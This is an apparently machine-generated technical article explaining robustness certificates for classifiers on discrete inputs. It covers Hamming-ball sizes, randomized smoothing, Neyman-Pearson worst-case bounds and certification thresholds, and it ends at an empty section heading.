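# Certified robustness of classifiers over discrete feature spaces

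## What does a robustness certificate promise when inputs are discrete?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list. Small deliberate alterations to the input can often change the label, and researchers call an altered input whose label changes an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit changes the label. Certified robustness is the part of machine learning that studies these proofs.

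Most work on certificates concerns continuous inputs, such as pixel brightnesses, which an adversary can change by tiny amounts. But many inputs are discrete. A black-and-white scan is a string of bits. Chemists describe a molecule by a "fingerprint", a list of bits that record which substructures are present. A sentence is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and a social network is a table with one bit for every pair of members, set to 1 if they are linked. The US standards agency NIST (2025) names discreteness as one of the main difficulties in studying attacks on language models. It also notes that attacks from continuous domains tend to produce inputs that could not exist when applied to network traffic or program files.

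A discrete input consists of d features, each taking one of K values. An adversary can replace a word but can't change it by a small percentage, so the natural budget is the number of features changed. The adversary may change at most r of the d features, each to any other value. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a fake-news detector that reads a social network. Someone who wants a false story to pass can add or delete a few links in the network, or edit a few words of the story.

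### The size of a Hamming ball

The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. The machine-learning literature also calls it ℓ0 distance. The Hamming ball of radius r around an input x, written $B_r(x)$, is the set of all inputs within Hamming distance r of x, and it contains everything the adversary can produce. To count its members, choose which i features to change, then choose one of the K − 1 other values for each, and add up over i:

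$$|B_r(x)| = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{d}{i}(K-1)^i.$$

The most direct way to prove robustness is to run the classifier on every member of the ball and confirm that the label never changes. For a 28 × 28 black-and-white image of a handwritten digit, d is 784 and K is 2. There are 784 neighbours at distance 1 and 306,936 at distance 2, few enough for Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) to search them all in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. At distance exactly 5 there are about 2.4 trillion, and a machine that classified a million images per second would need four weeks to check them for one test image. The count grows faster with more values per feature. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features with 256 values each, and about 737 trillion neighbours at distance 2.

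The same is true of text. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied typing errors in film-review sentences, allowing each character to be replaced only by one adjacent key. For the longest sentence in their test set, the ball contained 206 variants at one typo, 21,116 at two and 1,436,026 at three. These are exactly the sizes of Hamming balls over 205 bits. For longer news texts, they could not enumerate the variants beyond two typos.

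### Failed attacks and proofs

Checking every input in the ball is usually infeasible, so researchers commonly test robustness by attacking the classifier with an algorithm that searches the ball for an input that changes the label. If the search finds one, the classifier is not robust at x. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might still succeed.

Huang and colleagues tested how misleading a failed attack can be, using sentences short enough to check every variant. They attacked a model trained on adversarial examples with a standard search algorithm called HotFlip, allowing up to three typos per sentence. The model still classified 74.9% of test sentences correctly, but when they checked every allowed combination of typos, that figure fell to 25.8%. HotFlip had therefore missed a successful attack on about half of the test sentences. For example,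 it missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched the model's prediction from negative to positive. The gap was only about two points (76.8% against 74.6%) when the team allowed synonym swaps instead of typos and the ball never held more than 5,136 sentences, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when the ball is larger.

A certificate does not depend on anyone's skill at attacking, whereas a defence that withstands known attacks may fail against better ones. NIST describes how two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and how a later team defeated thirteen published defences, most of which had looked sound against the attacks of their day.

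Some certificates are computed from the model's own arithmetic, which requires full knowledge of the model. Exact solvers translate a network into a system of constraints and determine whether any permitted input receives a different label. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, built one for graph neural networks, which classify a node by passing messages along its edges. The solver needs every weight, the activation function, the rule by which a node combines its neighbours' messages, and a list of the edges open to attack. When it finishes, it returns either a proof or a counterexample, such as a single added edge that made the network label a fraudulent user in an Amazon dataset as honest. They tested it on three-layer networks with a limit of 300 seconds per question, and the computation required grows quickly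 with the number of editable edges. Interval bounds take less computation but are looser. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the adversary swap every word for a similar one, which gives a typical film review about 10³¹ variants. For each position in the text, they computed the smallest box containing the word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words in the model) of all permitted words. They then pushed the boxes through the network, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate value. The method needs the word vectors and a bounding formula for every type of layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no usable interval result for BERT, a deep language model, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth.

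### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires none of this knowledge. It relies only on the labels the model returns for its inputs, and it obtains a guarantee by changing how the model is used.

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. Choose a random noise process φ that acts on each feature separately and changes it with probability β. For a black-and-white image the simplest choice is to flip each pixel with probability β; at β = 0.2 this flips about 157 of the 784 pixels. Now run f on many noisy copies of the input x and record how often each label comes out. The label probability of a label y is

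$$p_y(x) = \Pr[f(\phi(x)) = y],$$

the probability that the base classifier outputs y on a noisy copy of x. The smoothed classifier g is the classifier that returns the label with the highest label probability, and p without a subscript stands for that highest probability at the clean input.

Certification usually relies on a slightly stricter rule, in which a label counts only if its probability exceeds a decision threshold τ. The threshold is normally one half, since a label with more than half of the probability must be the most probable. With two labels, this is the same as a majority vote. With more than two, some inputs get no certificate. For example, if three labels have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, g still returns the first, but that label does not pass the threshold. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al.,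 2026) certifies a safety filter for harmful content and sets τ far below one half, so that a modest share of "unsafe" votes is enough to keep content flagged. Lowering τ enlarges the certified radius, but it also means accepting verdicts in which the base classifier is less confident.

Voting over noisy copies limits how much an adversary can change the result. Suppose the adversary flips one pixel. The noise already flips that pixel in one copy out of five, so the clean and altered images produce many of the same noisy copies, at somewhat different frequencies. The base classifier may respond erratically to any particular copy, but the frequency of its answers can't change more than the frequencies of the copies do. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this overlap yields bounds on the label probability at the altered input that depend only on p and the size of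 the alteration, not on the model's architecture.

The certificate for a single altered input $\tilde x$ makes this precise. Nothing is known about f except its label probability p at x, so consider every classifier h that has the same label probability there, and take the one that does worst at $\tilde x$:

$$\rho_{x,\tilde x}(p) = \min_{h:\ \Pr[h(\phi(x))=y]=p}\ \Pr[h(\phi(\tilde x))=y].$$

The base classifier is one of the candidates h, so its label probability at $\tilde x$ is at least $\rho_{x,\tilde x}(p)$. If this minimum exceeds τ, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at $\tilde x$ as at x. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, gives the minimum. With β = 0.2 and p = 0.95, the minimum is 0.80 when $\tilde x$ differs from x in one pixel and 0.35 when it differs in two.

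A certificate for the whole ball requires the condition to hold at every member:

$$\min_{\tilde x \in B_r(x)} \rho_{x,\tilde x}(p) > \tau.$$

Lee and colleagues proved that if the noise treats all features and all values alike, the minimum depends on $\tilde x$ only through its distance from x. It therefore has to be calculated only once for each distance, not for each of the trillions of neighbours. All 306,936 two-pixel alterations share the value 0.35, and a single calculation likewise covers the 2.4 trillion alterations at distance 5.

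The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the ball certificate holds. In the example it is 1, because the value at radius 1, 0.80, is above one half and the value at radius 2, 0.35, is below. A label probability of 0.99 would raise the certified radius to 2. The radius is conservative because it must hold for the worst classifier consistent with p, and the actual base classifier is rarely that bad. An input that fails the test at radius 2 may have no adversarial example at distance 2. In practice, one must estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so there is a small probability, commonly 0.1%, that the stated radius is too large.

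Because Hamming distance is symmetric, a certificate computed around an altered input also covers the original, provided the original is within the certified radius. For example, the operator of a spam filter sees only the message that arrives, which may already be altered. If the filter certifies radius 3 around that message, and the sender changed at most three words of the original, then the smoothed classifier would have given the original the same label.

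### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f. Since f can remain as fragile as before, someone who certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee. To benefit from the certificate, one has to run f on many noisy copies of each input.

A certificate also does not imply that the prediction is correct. A classifier that returns "7" for every image has label probability 1 everywhere, so it is certifiably robust at every radius, even on pictures of a 4. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that the smoothed classifier is correct at x when the base classifier's most likely answer on noisy copies of x is correct. That depends on how well the base classifier was trained to handle noise, which no theorem about noise can guarantee.

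For this reason researchers report certified accuracy at r, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. On black-and-white handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues obtained 92.1% at r = 1, 35.7% at r = 5 and 9.7% at r = 7. At r = 5, this means the classifier labeled more than a third of the test images correctly and, up to the small sampling risk, none of the roughly 2.4 trillion five-pixel alterations of each image could change its label. Of the remaining images, some were mislabeled, some are vulnerable, and some are robust but the method cannot prove it.

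### How the method arose

Researchers first used voting over noisy inputs as a defence without proving that it worked. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues supplied the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds randomness to computations on a database so that changing one record barely shifts the distribution of the results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records, so the privacy bound limited how far a few altered pixels could shift the label probabilities. The standard definition of differential privacy uses Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ between two databases, but their system used continuous noise, either Gaussian or Laplace. Their system was also the first certified defence to scale to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

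Their bound certified a smaller radius than the label probabilities justified. A second group tightened it later in 2018, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues replaced the privacy inequalities with a Neyman-Pearson argument. For Gaussian noise, they proved that their radius is the largest anyone can certify from the label probabilities alone. Lee and colleagues extended the argument to discrete noise and Hamming distance the same year. In 2020 Bojchevski and colleagues made the computation much faster and adapted the noise to graphs, where most possible links are absent. More recent work treats continuous and discrete inputs together. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) recovers the Gaussian bound and certificates for randomly altered text from a single procedure, and Delattre and colleagues certify inputs against an adversary who alters an image and its accompanying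 text at once.

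## How does the Neyman-Pearson lemma find the worst possible classifier?

A certificate for a perturbed input $\tilde x$ depends on the minimum ρ, the lowest label probability at $\tilde x$ among all classifiers whose label probability at x is p. There are too many of these classifiers to try one by one, because a black-and-white image of 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) possible noisy copies, and a classifier may label each one independently. Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved an equivalent problem in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Their solution gives a simple rule for ranking the noisy copies.

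Some notation makes the problem exact. Let $\mu(z)$ be the probability that the noise turns the clean input x into the noisy copy z, and let $\tilde\mu(z)$ be the probability that it turns the perturbed input $\tilde x$ into z. These are the clean mass and the perturbed mass of z. Describe a classifier by a function h, where h(z) is the probability that it returns the label y when it receives z. An ordinary neural network gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, so its h(z) is always 0 or 1. The search also admits classifiers that answer at random, with any h(z) in between. Extra candidates can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the resulting bound still holds for ordinary networks. The problem is then

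$$\rho(p) = \min_{h}\ \sum_z h(z)\,\tilde\mu(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z h(z)\,\mu(z) = p,\quad 0 \le h(z) \le 1.$$

The sum on the left is the label probability at the perturbed input, and the equation on the right sets the label probability at the clean input to p.

In the example with β = 0.2, an adversary has flipped two pixels. The other 782 pixels are identical in the two images, so they have no effect on the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the values of the two altered pixels in the noisy copy. Starting from the clean image, the noisy copy matches the clean image at both of these pixels with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, at exactly one with probability 0.32, and at neither with probability 0.04. Starting from the perturbed image, the same three outcomes have probabilities 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, because the noise must flip both pixels to restore the clean values.

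| The two pixels in the noisy copy | Clean mass | Perturbed mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the clean image | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| One matches each image | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Both match the perturbed image | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

A classifier with p = 0.95 returns some other label on 5% of the noisy copies of the clean image x. The effect of the attack depends on which copies those are. If the classifier errs equally often on all three kinds of copy, its label probability at the perturbed image $\tilde x$ is also 0.95. The worst classifier gets every copy that matches the perturbed image wrong, because these make up only 4% of the clean copies but 64% of the perturbed ones. Its remaining 1% of errors fall in the middle row, so its label probability at $\tilde x$ is 0.04 + 0.31 = 0.35, the lowest possible for a classifier with p = 0.95.

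### The worst classifier is the best test

Neyman and Pearson studied how to choose between two explanations of some data: the null hypothesis, which is the one under test, and its rival, the alternative. A test is a rule that rejects the null hypothesis whenever the data fall in a certain set, which they called the critical region. It can go wrong by rejecting a true null hypothesis or accepting a false one. They compared this with a problem Laplace had studied, how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, which requires weighing the risk of convicting an innocent man against that of acquitting a guilty one.

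The significance level of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its power is the probability that it does so when the alternative is true. Many critical regions have the same significance level, and Neyman and Pearson looked for the one with the greatest power.

The choice of test can matter even when both tests are sensible. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, someone takes five measurements from a normal population with a known mean and tests whether the standard deviation is larger than claimed. One test averages the squared deviations from the known mean, and the other averages them from the sample mean. Both raise a false alarm 1% of the time. When the true standard deviation is twice the claimed one, the first test misses the difference 42% of the time and the second misses it 49% of the time. Neyman and Pearson proved that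 no test with the same false-alarm rate can miss it less often than the first.

In certification, a hypothesis test decides whether a noisy copy came from the clean input or the perturbed one. Any classifier can serve as this test, accepting the clean input as the source when it returns y and rejecting it otherwise.

| Hypothesis testing | Certification | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The noisy copy came from x | Masses 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 |
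| Alternative hypothesis | The noisy copy came from $\tilde x$ | Masses 0.04, 0.32, 0.64 |
| Significance level | 1 − p | 0.05 |
| Power | 1 − (label probability at $\tilde x$) | 0.65 at most |

The test's power is one minus the label probability at $\tilde x$, so the worst classifier for the defender is the most powerful test at level 1 − p, the one that best distinguishes clean copies from perturbed ones. At p = 0.95, this is the best test at the 5% level, and its power of 0.65 leaves a label probability of 0.35. Lee and colleagues instead count the answer y as the rejection, so the significance level is p and the worst classifier is the least powerful test. Both conventions give the same minimum label probability.

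### Why the likelihood ratio gives the order

The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy z is $\eta(z) = \mu(z)/\tilde\mu(z)$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst classifier accepts noisy copies (returns y on them) in decreasing order of this ratio until their total clean mass equals p, and rejects the rest.

The reciprocal, $1/\eta$, is the amount of perturbed mass that comes with each unit of clean mass. In the example, it is 1/16 for copies that match the clean image, 1 for mixed copies, and 16 for copies that match the perturbed image. The classifier has to collect an amount p of clean mass, here 0.95, and it collects the least perturbed mass by taking the copies with the lowest $1/\eta$ first.

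The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose some classifier h breaks the order: it does not fully accept a copy a, although it accepts at least part of a copy b with a lower ratio. Reduce h(b) a little, so that the accepted clean mass falls by a small amount ε, and raise h(a) until the accepted clean mass has recovered. The label probability at x is still p. The label probability at $\tilde x$ has changed by

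$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\eta(a)} - \frac{1}{\eta(b)}\right),$$

which is negative because η(a) is larger than η(b). So h was not the minimum. Since there are finitely many noisy copies, a minimum exists, and it must be a classifier that no exchange can improve. Only a classifier that follows the order has this property. Two such classifiers can differ only in how they treat copies whose ratios are equal, which has no effect on either label probability.

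In the example, a classifier could make all its errors on mixed copies. It would accept everything in the top and bottom rows of the first table and 0.27 of the 0.32 in the middle row, so its label probability would be 0.95 at both images. If it instead rejected every copy in the bottom row and accepted 0.31 of the middle row, its label probability at the clean image would still be 0.95. At the perturbed image, the label probability would lose 0.64 and gain 0.04, falling from 0.95 to 0.35.

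Neyman and Pearson compared the region that their rule selects with any other region that has the same probability under the null hypothesis. They removed the part the two regions share, which leaves two remainders that still have equal probability under the null hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is at least as favourable at every point in the remainder of the rule's region as at any point in the other remainder, so the rule's region has at least as much power. In the Gaussian case that Cohen and colleagues solved, the worst classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary.

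The ratio can also be infinite or zero, when one of the two inputs cannot produce a given copy. The worst classifier first accepts copies that only the clean input can produce, because they add clean mass without adding perturbed mass. It never accepts copies that only the perturbed input can produce, since they would add perturbed mass without adding clean mass. Lee and colleagues introduce their method with noise of this sort. Suppose the input is one number and the noise adds a value drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. If the adversary shifts the input by 0.4, then 20% of the clean copies fall where no perturbed copy can. Accepting that 20% adds no perturbed mass. The ratio is 1 wherever the two ranges overlap, so the rest of the clean mass that the worst classifier accepts adds an equal amount of perturbed mass. At p = 0.95 the bound is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

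The minimum is also black-box tight, meaning that no better bound can be derived from only the label probability p and the noise distribution. The classifier that attains it satisfies every condition in the problem, so it could be the base classifier. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, call a certificate tight when it comes from an exact solution of this minimisation.

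### The linear program and the greedy algorithm

Ranking $10^{236}$ noisy copies is no more practical than searching over classifiers, but many copies share the same ratio. Copies with the same ratio form a constant-ratio region. The example has three, one for each row of the first table. Within a region, only the total clean mass of the accepted copies affects the label probabilities, because all the copies have the same ratio. Lee and colleagues therefore replace h by its average over each region, weighted by clean mass, which leaves both label probabilities unchanged. This reduces h from a function on $10^{236}$ copies to a list of n numbers, one for each of the n regions.

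Write $\mu_i$ and $\tilde\mu_i$ for the clean and perturbed mass of region i, and $h_i$ for the fraction of it that the classifier accepts. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, state the result as a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear:

$$\rho(p) = \min_{h_1,\dots,h_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\tilde\mu_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\mu_i = p,\quad 0 \le h_i \le 1.$$

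General-purpose software can solve linear programs, but this one doesn't need it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* identifies it with the fractional knapsack problem, a textbook exercise in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut to any size, such as flour or gold dust. Here the capacity is p, the weight of an item is its clean mass, and its value is its perturbed mass. The textbook packer wants the most valuable bag and may leave space empty. In certification the bag must be exactly full and its value as low as possible. The usual greedy method works for both:

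1. Sort the regions so that $\eta_1 \ge \eta_2 \ge \dots \ge \eta_n$.
2. Accept whole regions in this order, adding up their clean and perturbed masses, for as long as the total clean mass stays at or below p.
3. From the next region, m, accept just the fraction that brings the clean mass to p.
4. Return the accumulated perturbed mass.

In a formula, with m as the region that the algorithm cuts,

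$$\rho(p) = \sum_{i<m} \tilde\mu_i + \frac{1}{\eta_m}\Big(p - \sum_{i<m}\mu_i\Big).$$

Once the regions are in order, the algorithm needs only one pass through the list. At a label probability of p = 0.95, it accepts the whole region that matches the clean image, which uses 0.64 of the capacity and adds 0.04 of perturbed mass. It fills the remaining 0.31 from the mixed region, where each unit of capacity adds one unit of perturbed mass, for a total of 0.35. At p = 0.97, it accepts both regions in full, using 0.96 of the capacity for 0.36 of perturbed mass. It takes the last 0.01 from the copies that match the perturbed image, where each unit of capacity adds 16 units of perturbed mass, so the total rises by 0.16 to 0.52. This bound is above one half, so the smoothed classifier's answer is certain to survive this attack.

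Anyone can check such a result without trusting the program that produced it. Choose any number λ ≥ 0. Every classifier with label probability p at x satisfies

$$\sum_i h_i\,\tilde\mu_i \;=\; \lambda p + \sum_i h_i\,(\tilde\mu_i - \lambda\mu_i) \;\ge\; \lambda p - \sum_i \max(0,\ \lambda\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i),$$

because the middle expression is smallest when $h_i$ is 1 wherever the bracket is negative and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is therefore a valid lower bound for every λ. In the theory of linear programming this is the dual problem, and the best λ is the price of the region that the greedy algorithm cuts. At p = 0.95 that price is 1, and the formula gives 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, in agreement with the algorithm. A poorer choice, such as λ = 2, gives 0.34, which is slightly weaker but still correct.

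The method is practical only if there are few regions and their masses can be calculated, so each kind of noise needs its own way of counting them.

### Ties

The worst classifier at p = 0.95 accepts 0.31/0.32, or about 97%, of the mixed region. It has to split the region because no cutoff on the likelihood ratio gives a label probability of exactly 0.95. Accepting every copy whose ratio is above a cutoff and rejecting the rest can only give a clean mass of 0, 0.64, 0.96 or 1.

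Neyman and Pearson assumed that probabilities vary continuously over the possible data. In a problem such as their test of spread, one can therefore adjust the cutoff until the critical region has exactly the desired significance level. Scholten and colleagues also state the lemma with a single cutoff κ, chosen so that the accepted set has clean mass exactly p, but for discrete noise there is usually no such κ.

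The statistician K. D. Tocher dealt with the discrete case in 1950, in *Extension of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Tests to Discontinuous Variates*. When the data fall exactly on the cutoff, the test rejects at random, with the probability that brings the significance level to its target. Tocher applied this to tables of counts, such as the numbers of patients who did and did not recover under each of two treatments. Because counts are whole numbers, the standard "exact test" for these tables can reach only certain significance levels. Tocher showed that adding randomisation to reach the desired level gives the most powerful test against a one-sided alternative, for instance that one treatment is better. Lee and colleagues and Scholten and colleagues both cite this work for the discrete lemma.

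Most statisticians would not use a randomised test in practice, since it can mean letting a random number decide whether a drug trial succeeded. Certification avoids this difficulty because the worst classifier is used only to calculate a bound and is never run. The example also doesn't depend on random answers. The mixed region contains $2^{783}$ different images, so a deterministic classifier could accept some of them, reject the others, and come extremely close to the required 97%.

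Ignoring the tie can produce a false certificate. Suppose p = 0.97 and we accept only whole regions. Rounding up accepts all three and gives a bound of 1, which would mean that the attack has no effect, but a classifier with p = 0.97 can fall to 0.52. Rounding down is safe, but it stops at a clean mass of 0.96 and gives a bound of 0.36, so we lose a certificate that the label probability justifies.

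### Why a low estimate of p is safe

We can't find p exactly by sampling, but we can find a number that is very probably below p. We can use that number in place of p only if the bound never falls as p rises.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves this in a few lines. Let h be the worst classifier at label probability p, and let q be a smaller number. Multiply every value of h by q/p. The result is still a permissible classifier, since all its values remain between 0 and 1, and its label probability at x is q. Its label probability at $\tilde x$ has shrunk by the same factor. The minimum at q can be no higher than this, so

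$$\rho(q) \le \frac{q}{p}\,\rho(p) \le \rho(p).$$

If q underestimates p, then ρ(q) is at most ρ(p), which is at most the base classifier's actual label probability at $\tilde x$, so an underestimate can't create a false certificate. It can miss a valid one, however. If p is 0.97 and the estimate is 0.95, the calculated bound is 0.35 instead of 0.52, and the two-pixel attack goes uncertified even though the smoothed classifier is robust to it. Overestimating p is dangerous because if p is 0.95 and someone enters 0.97, they will claim a guarantee that the evidence does not support.

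For the same reason, the minimum does not depend on whether the problem requires a label probability of exactly p or at least p. Schuchardt and Günnemann use "at least", which also admits classifiers with a higher label probability at x, but none of these can have a label probability below ρ(p) at $\tilde x$.

Because the greedy algorithm adds regions one at a time, ρ(p) is made of straight segments that get steeper as p grows. The slope of each segment is the region's probability under the perturbed input divided by its probability under the clean input. In the example, the slope is 1/16 up to p = 0.64, then 1 up to p = 0.96, then 16, so the bound climbs from 0.36 to 1 between p = 0.96 and p = 1. When a label probability is close to 1, a small difference in it, or a small error in estimating it, therefore changes the bound a great deal.

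Lee and colleagues proved that ρ is continuous and, as long as every likelihood ratio is finite and above zero, strictly increasing from 0 to 1. One can then invert it to find the label probability p at which the bound is exactly one half. With β = 0.2, this threshold is 0.875 for one altered pixel and 0.96875 for two. The thresholds are the same for every image and model, so one can store them and certify each new image by comparing its estimated p with the stored values.

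The lemma can also bound the highest label probability that a rival label could reach at $\tilde x$. For this bound, the greedy algorithm runs in the opposite order and accepts the copies with the lowest ratios first. Suppose y has label probability 0.96 at the clean image and no other label has more than 0.02. After a two-pixel attack, y is guaranteed only 0.36, which fails the one-half rule. But a rival that starts at 0.02 can reach at most 0.02 × 16 = 0.32. The label y is still the most probable, so a smoothed classifier that returns the most frequent label will not change its answer. Lee and colleagues still used the one-half rule, because estimating the probability of every rival label from samples is statistically difficult.

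## What do the decision regions look like in Hamming space?

The greedy algorithm needs a list of constant-ratio regions with their clean and perturbed masses. Uniform replacement noise swaps each feature, with probability β, for another value chosen at random. For this noise, simple counting gives a list short enough to work through by hand, even for a photograph with 150,528 features.

### Regions for bits

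Take bits first, so that K = 2 and replacing a feature means flipping it. Call a bit disputed if the clean input x and the perturbed input $\tilde x$ have different values there. If the adversary changed r bits, there are r disputed bits and d − r undisputed ones. Because the noise acts on each bit separately, the likelihood ratio of a noisy copy z is a product with one factor per bit:

$$\eta(z) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\Pr[\phi(x)_k = z_k]}{\Pr[\phi(\tilde x)_k = z_k]}.$$

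At an undisputed bit the factor is 1, as in the two-pixel example. At a disputed bit, z agrees with one of the two inputs. If it agrees with x, the factor is (1 − β)/β, and if it agrees with $\tilde x$, the factor is β/(1 − β). Let q be the number of disputed bits that the noise has flipped away from their clean values. Then r − q factors are of the first kind and q are of the second, which gives

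$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\right)^{r-2q}.$$

The ratio depends on nothing but q, and q runs from 0 to r, so there are r + 1 regions. Region q contains every noisy copy with exactly q flips among the disputed bits and any values at all elsewhere. The probabilities of those other values add up to one, so the region's mass is the chance of q flips in r independent trials:

$$\mu_q = \binom{r}{q}\beta^q(1-\beta)^{r-q}, \qquad \tilde\mu_q = \binom{r}{q}(1-\beta)^q\beta^{r-q}.$$

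With β = 0.2 and three altered pixels, the list has four rows.

| Flips q among the three disputed pixels | Clean mass | Perturbed mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 1/64 |

These are binomial distributions, so certifying r flips at β = 0.2 is the same problem as guessing which of two coins someone tossed r times, when one lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. More tosses make the coins easier to tell apart, just as more altered pixels make it easier for the worst classifier to separate clean copies from perturbed ones.

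Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the greedy algorithm doesn't have to sort these regions. If β is below one half, the ratio falls as q rises, so the algorithm can visit the regions in the order q = 0, 1, 2, and so on, stopping when the clean mass reaches p. If β is above one half, the order reverses. At exactly one half every ratio is 1, because a bit flipped with probability one half carries no information about its original value. The certificate then holds at every radius, but the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to every input.

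### One pair of inputs for the whole ball

The masses and ratios above contain r and β but not x, $\tilde x$ or d. Lee and colleagues explain this with a canonical pair of inputs that can replace any other pair at distance r. The first is all zeros, and the second is r ones followed by zeros.

We can turn any pair at distance r into this one by reordering the features so that those where the two inputs differ come first, and then renaming the values at each position so that the clean value becomes 0 and, where the inputs differ, the perturbed value becomes 1. Neither step affects the noise, which treats all positions and all values alike. Both steps change the classifier, but the new classifier also has label probability p. Since ρ is the minimum over all classifiers with label probability p, it is the same for every pair at distance r.

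A certificate for the ball must also cover the inputs at smaller distances. The worst classifier for an attack on r − 1 features need only depend on those features, so changing one more feature doesn't change its label probability. The minimum at distance r therefore can't be higher than the minimum at distance r − 1, and an input that passes the test at distance r passes it at every smaller distance.

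One pair therefore determines the result for the whole ball. The thresholds also don't depend on input size. For the same β, a 784-pixel image and a 1,024-bit molecular fingerprint need the same label probability to certify four flips. If the noise flips ones and zeros at different rates, the argument fails, and additions and deletions must be counted separately.

### How high must the label probability be?

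The label probability that certifies r flips is the clean mass the greedy algorithm has accepted when its accepted perturbed mass reaches one half. For three flips, the first three rows of the table contain 0.488 of the perturbed mass and 0.992 of the clean mass. The remaining 0.012 of perturbed mass comes from the last row, where the clean mass is 1/64 of the perturbed mass. The threshold is therefore 0.992 + 0.012/64 = 0.9921875.

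The next table gives the thresholds at β = 0.2, rounded up where necessary. Its third column shows how often the base classifier may return another label on noisy copies of the clean input.

| Flips r | p must exceed | Errors must stay below | Share of the previous allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 12.5% | – |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 3.125% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.99219 | 0.781% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.99275 | 0.725% | 0.93 |
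| 5 | 0.99699 | 0.301% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.99901 | 0.099% | 0.33 |

The steps are uneven. The second and third flips each divide the permitted error rate by four, but the fourth hardly changes it.

To defeat the smoothed classifier, the worst classifier must be wrong on half of the perturbed copies, and it does so using the copies that are rarest under the clean input. The rarest are those that match the perturbed image at every disputed pixel. With three disputed pixels, these make up 0.8³ = 51.2% of the perturbed copies, which is enough. With four, they make up only 0.8⁴ = 41.0%, so the other 9% must come from copies that match at three of the four pixels. Per unit of perturbed mass, those use up 1/16 of a unit of clean mass, compared with 1/256 for copies that match at all four. The fourth pixel makes the fully matching copies rarer under the clean input, but there are no longer enough of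 them, and the two effects nearly cancel.

As long as the cheapest errors are enough, which means $(1-\beta)^r \ge 1/2$, the threshold has a simple formula:

$$1 - p = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^r.$$

At β = 0.2 this covers one, two and three flips. A similar near-tie occurs whenever the worst classifier has to move to another region, which happens about once every five flips. For example, the permitted error rate is 0.00837% at eight flips and 0.00812% at nine.

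The near-tie between the thresholds for r = 3 and r = 4 is visible in published results. On black-and-white handwritten digits, with β = 0.2, Lee and colleagues report certified accuracies of 77.4% at r = 2, 53.9% at r = 3 and 52.4% at r = 4. Accuracy falls by 23.5 points from two flips to three, but by only 1.5 from three to four. The second drop is small because few images had an estimated label probability between the two thresholds, 0.99219 and 0.99275, rather than because of anything about the digits or the network. Knowing where these gaps lie helps when comparing two models at a single radius, since a slightly better model may gain a great deal at one radius and almost nothing at the next.

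A higher β lowers all the thresholds. At β = 0.4, they are 0.667, 0.700, 0.747 and 0.796 for one to four flips. At β = 0.1, they are 0.944, 0.994, 0.9993 and 0.99992, so certifying four flips requires the base classifier to misclassify fewer than one in 13,000 noisy copies. But heavier noise makes it harder to reach a given label probability. When Lee and colleagues randomly replaced colour values in ImageNet images, the smoothed classifier's accuracy without any attack fell from 66.6% at β = 0.5 to 35.0% at β = 0.9.

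### More than two values

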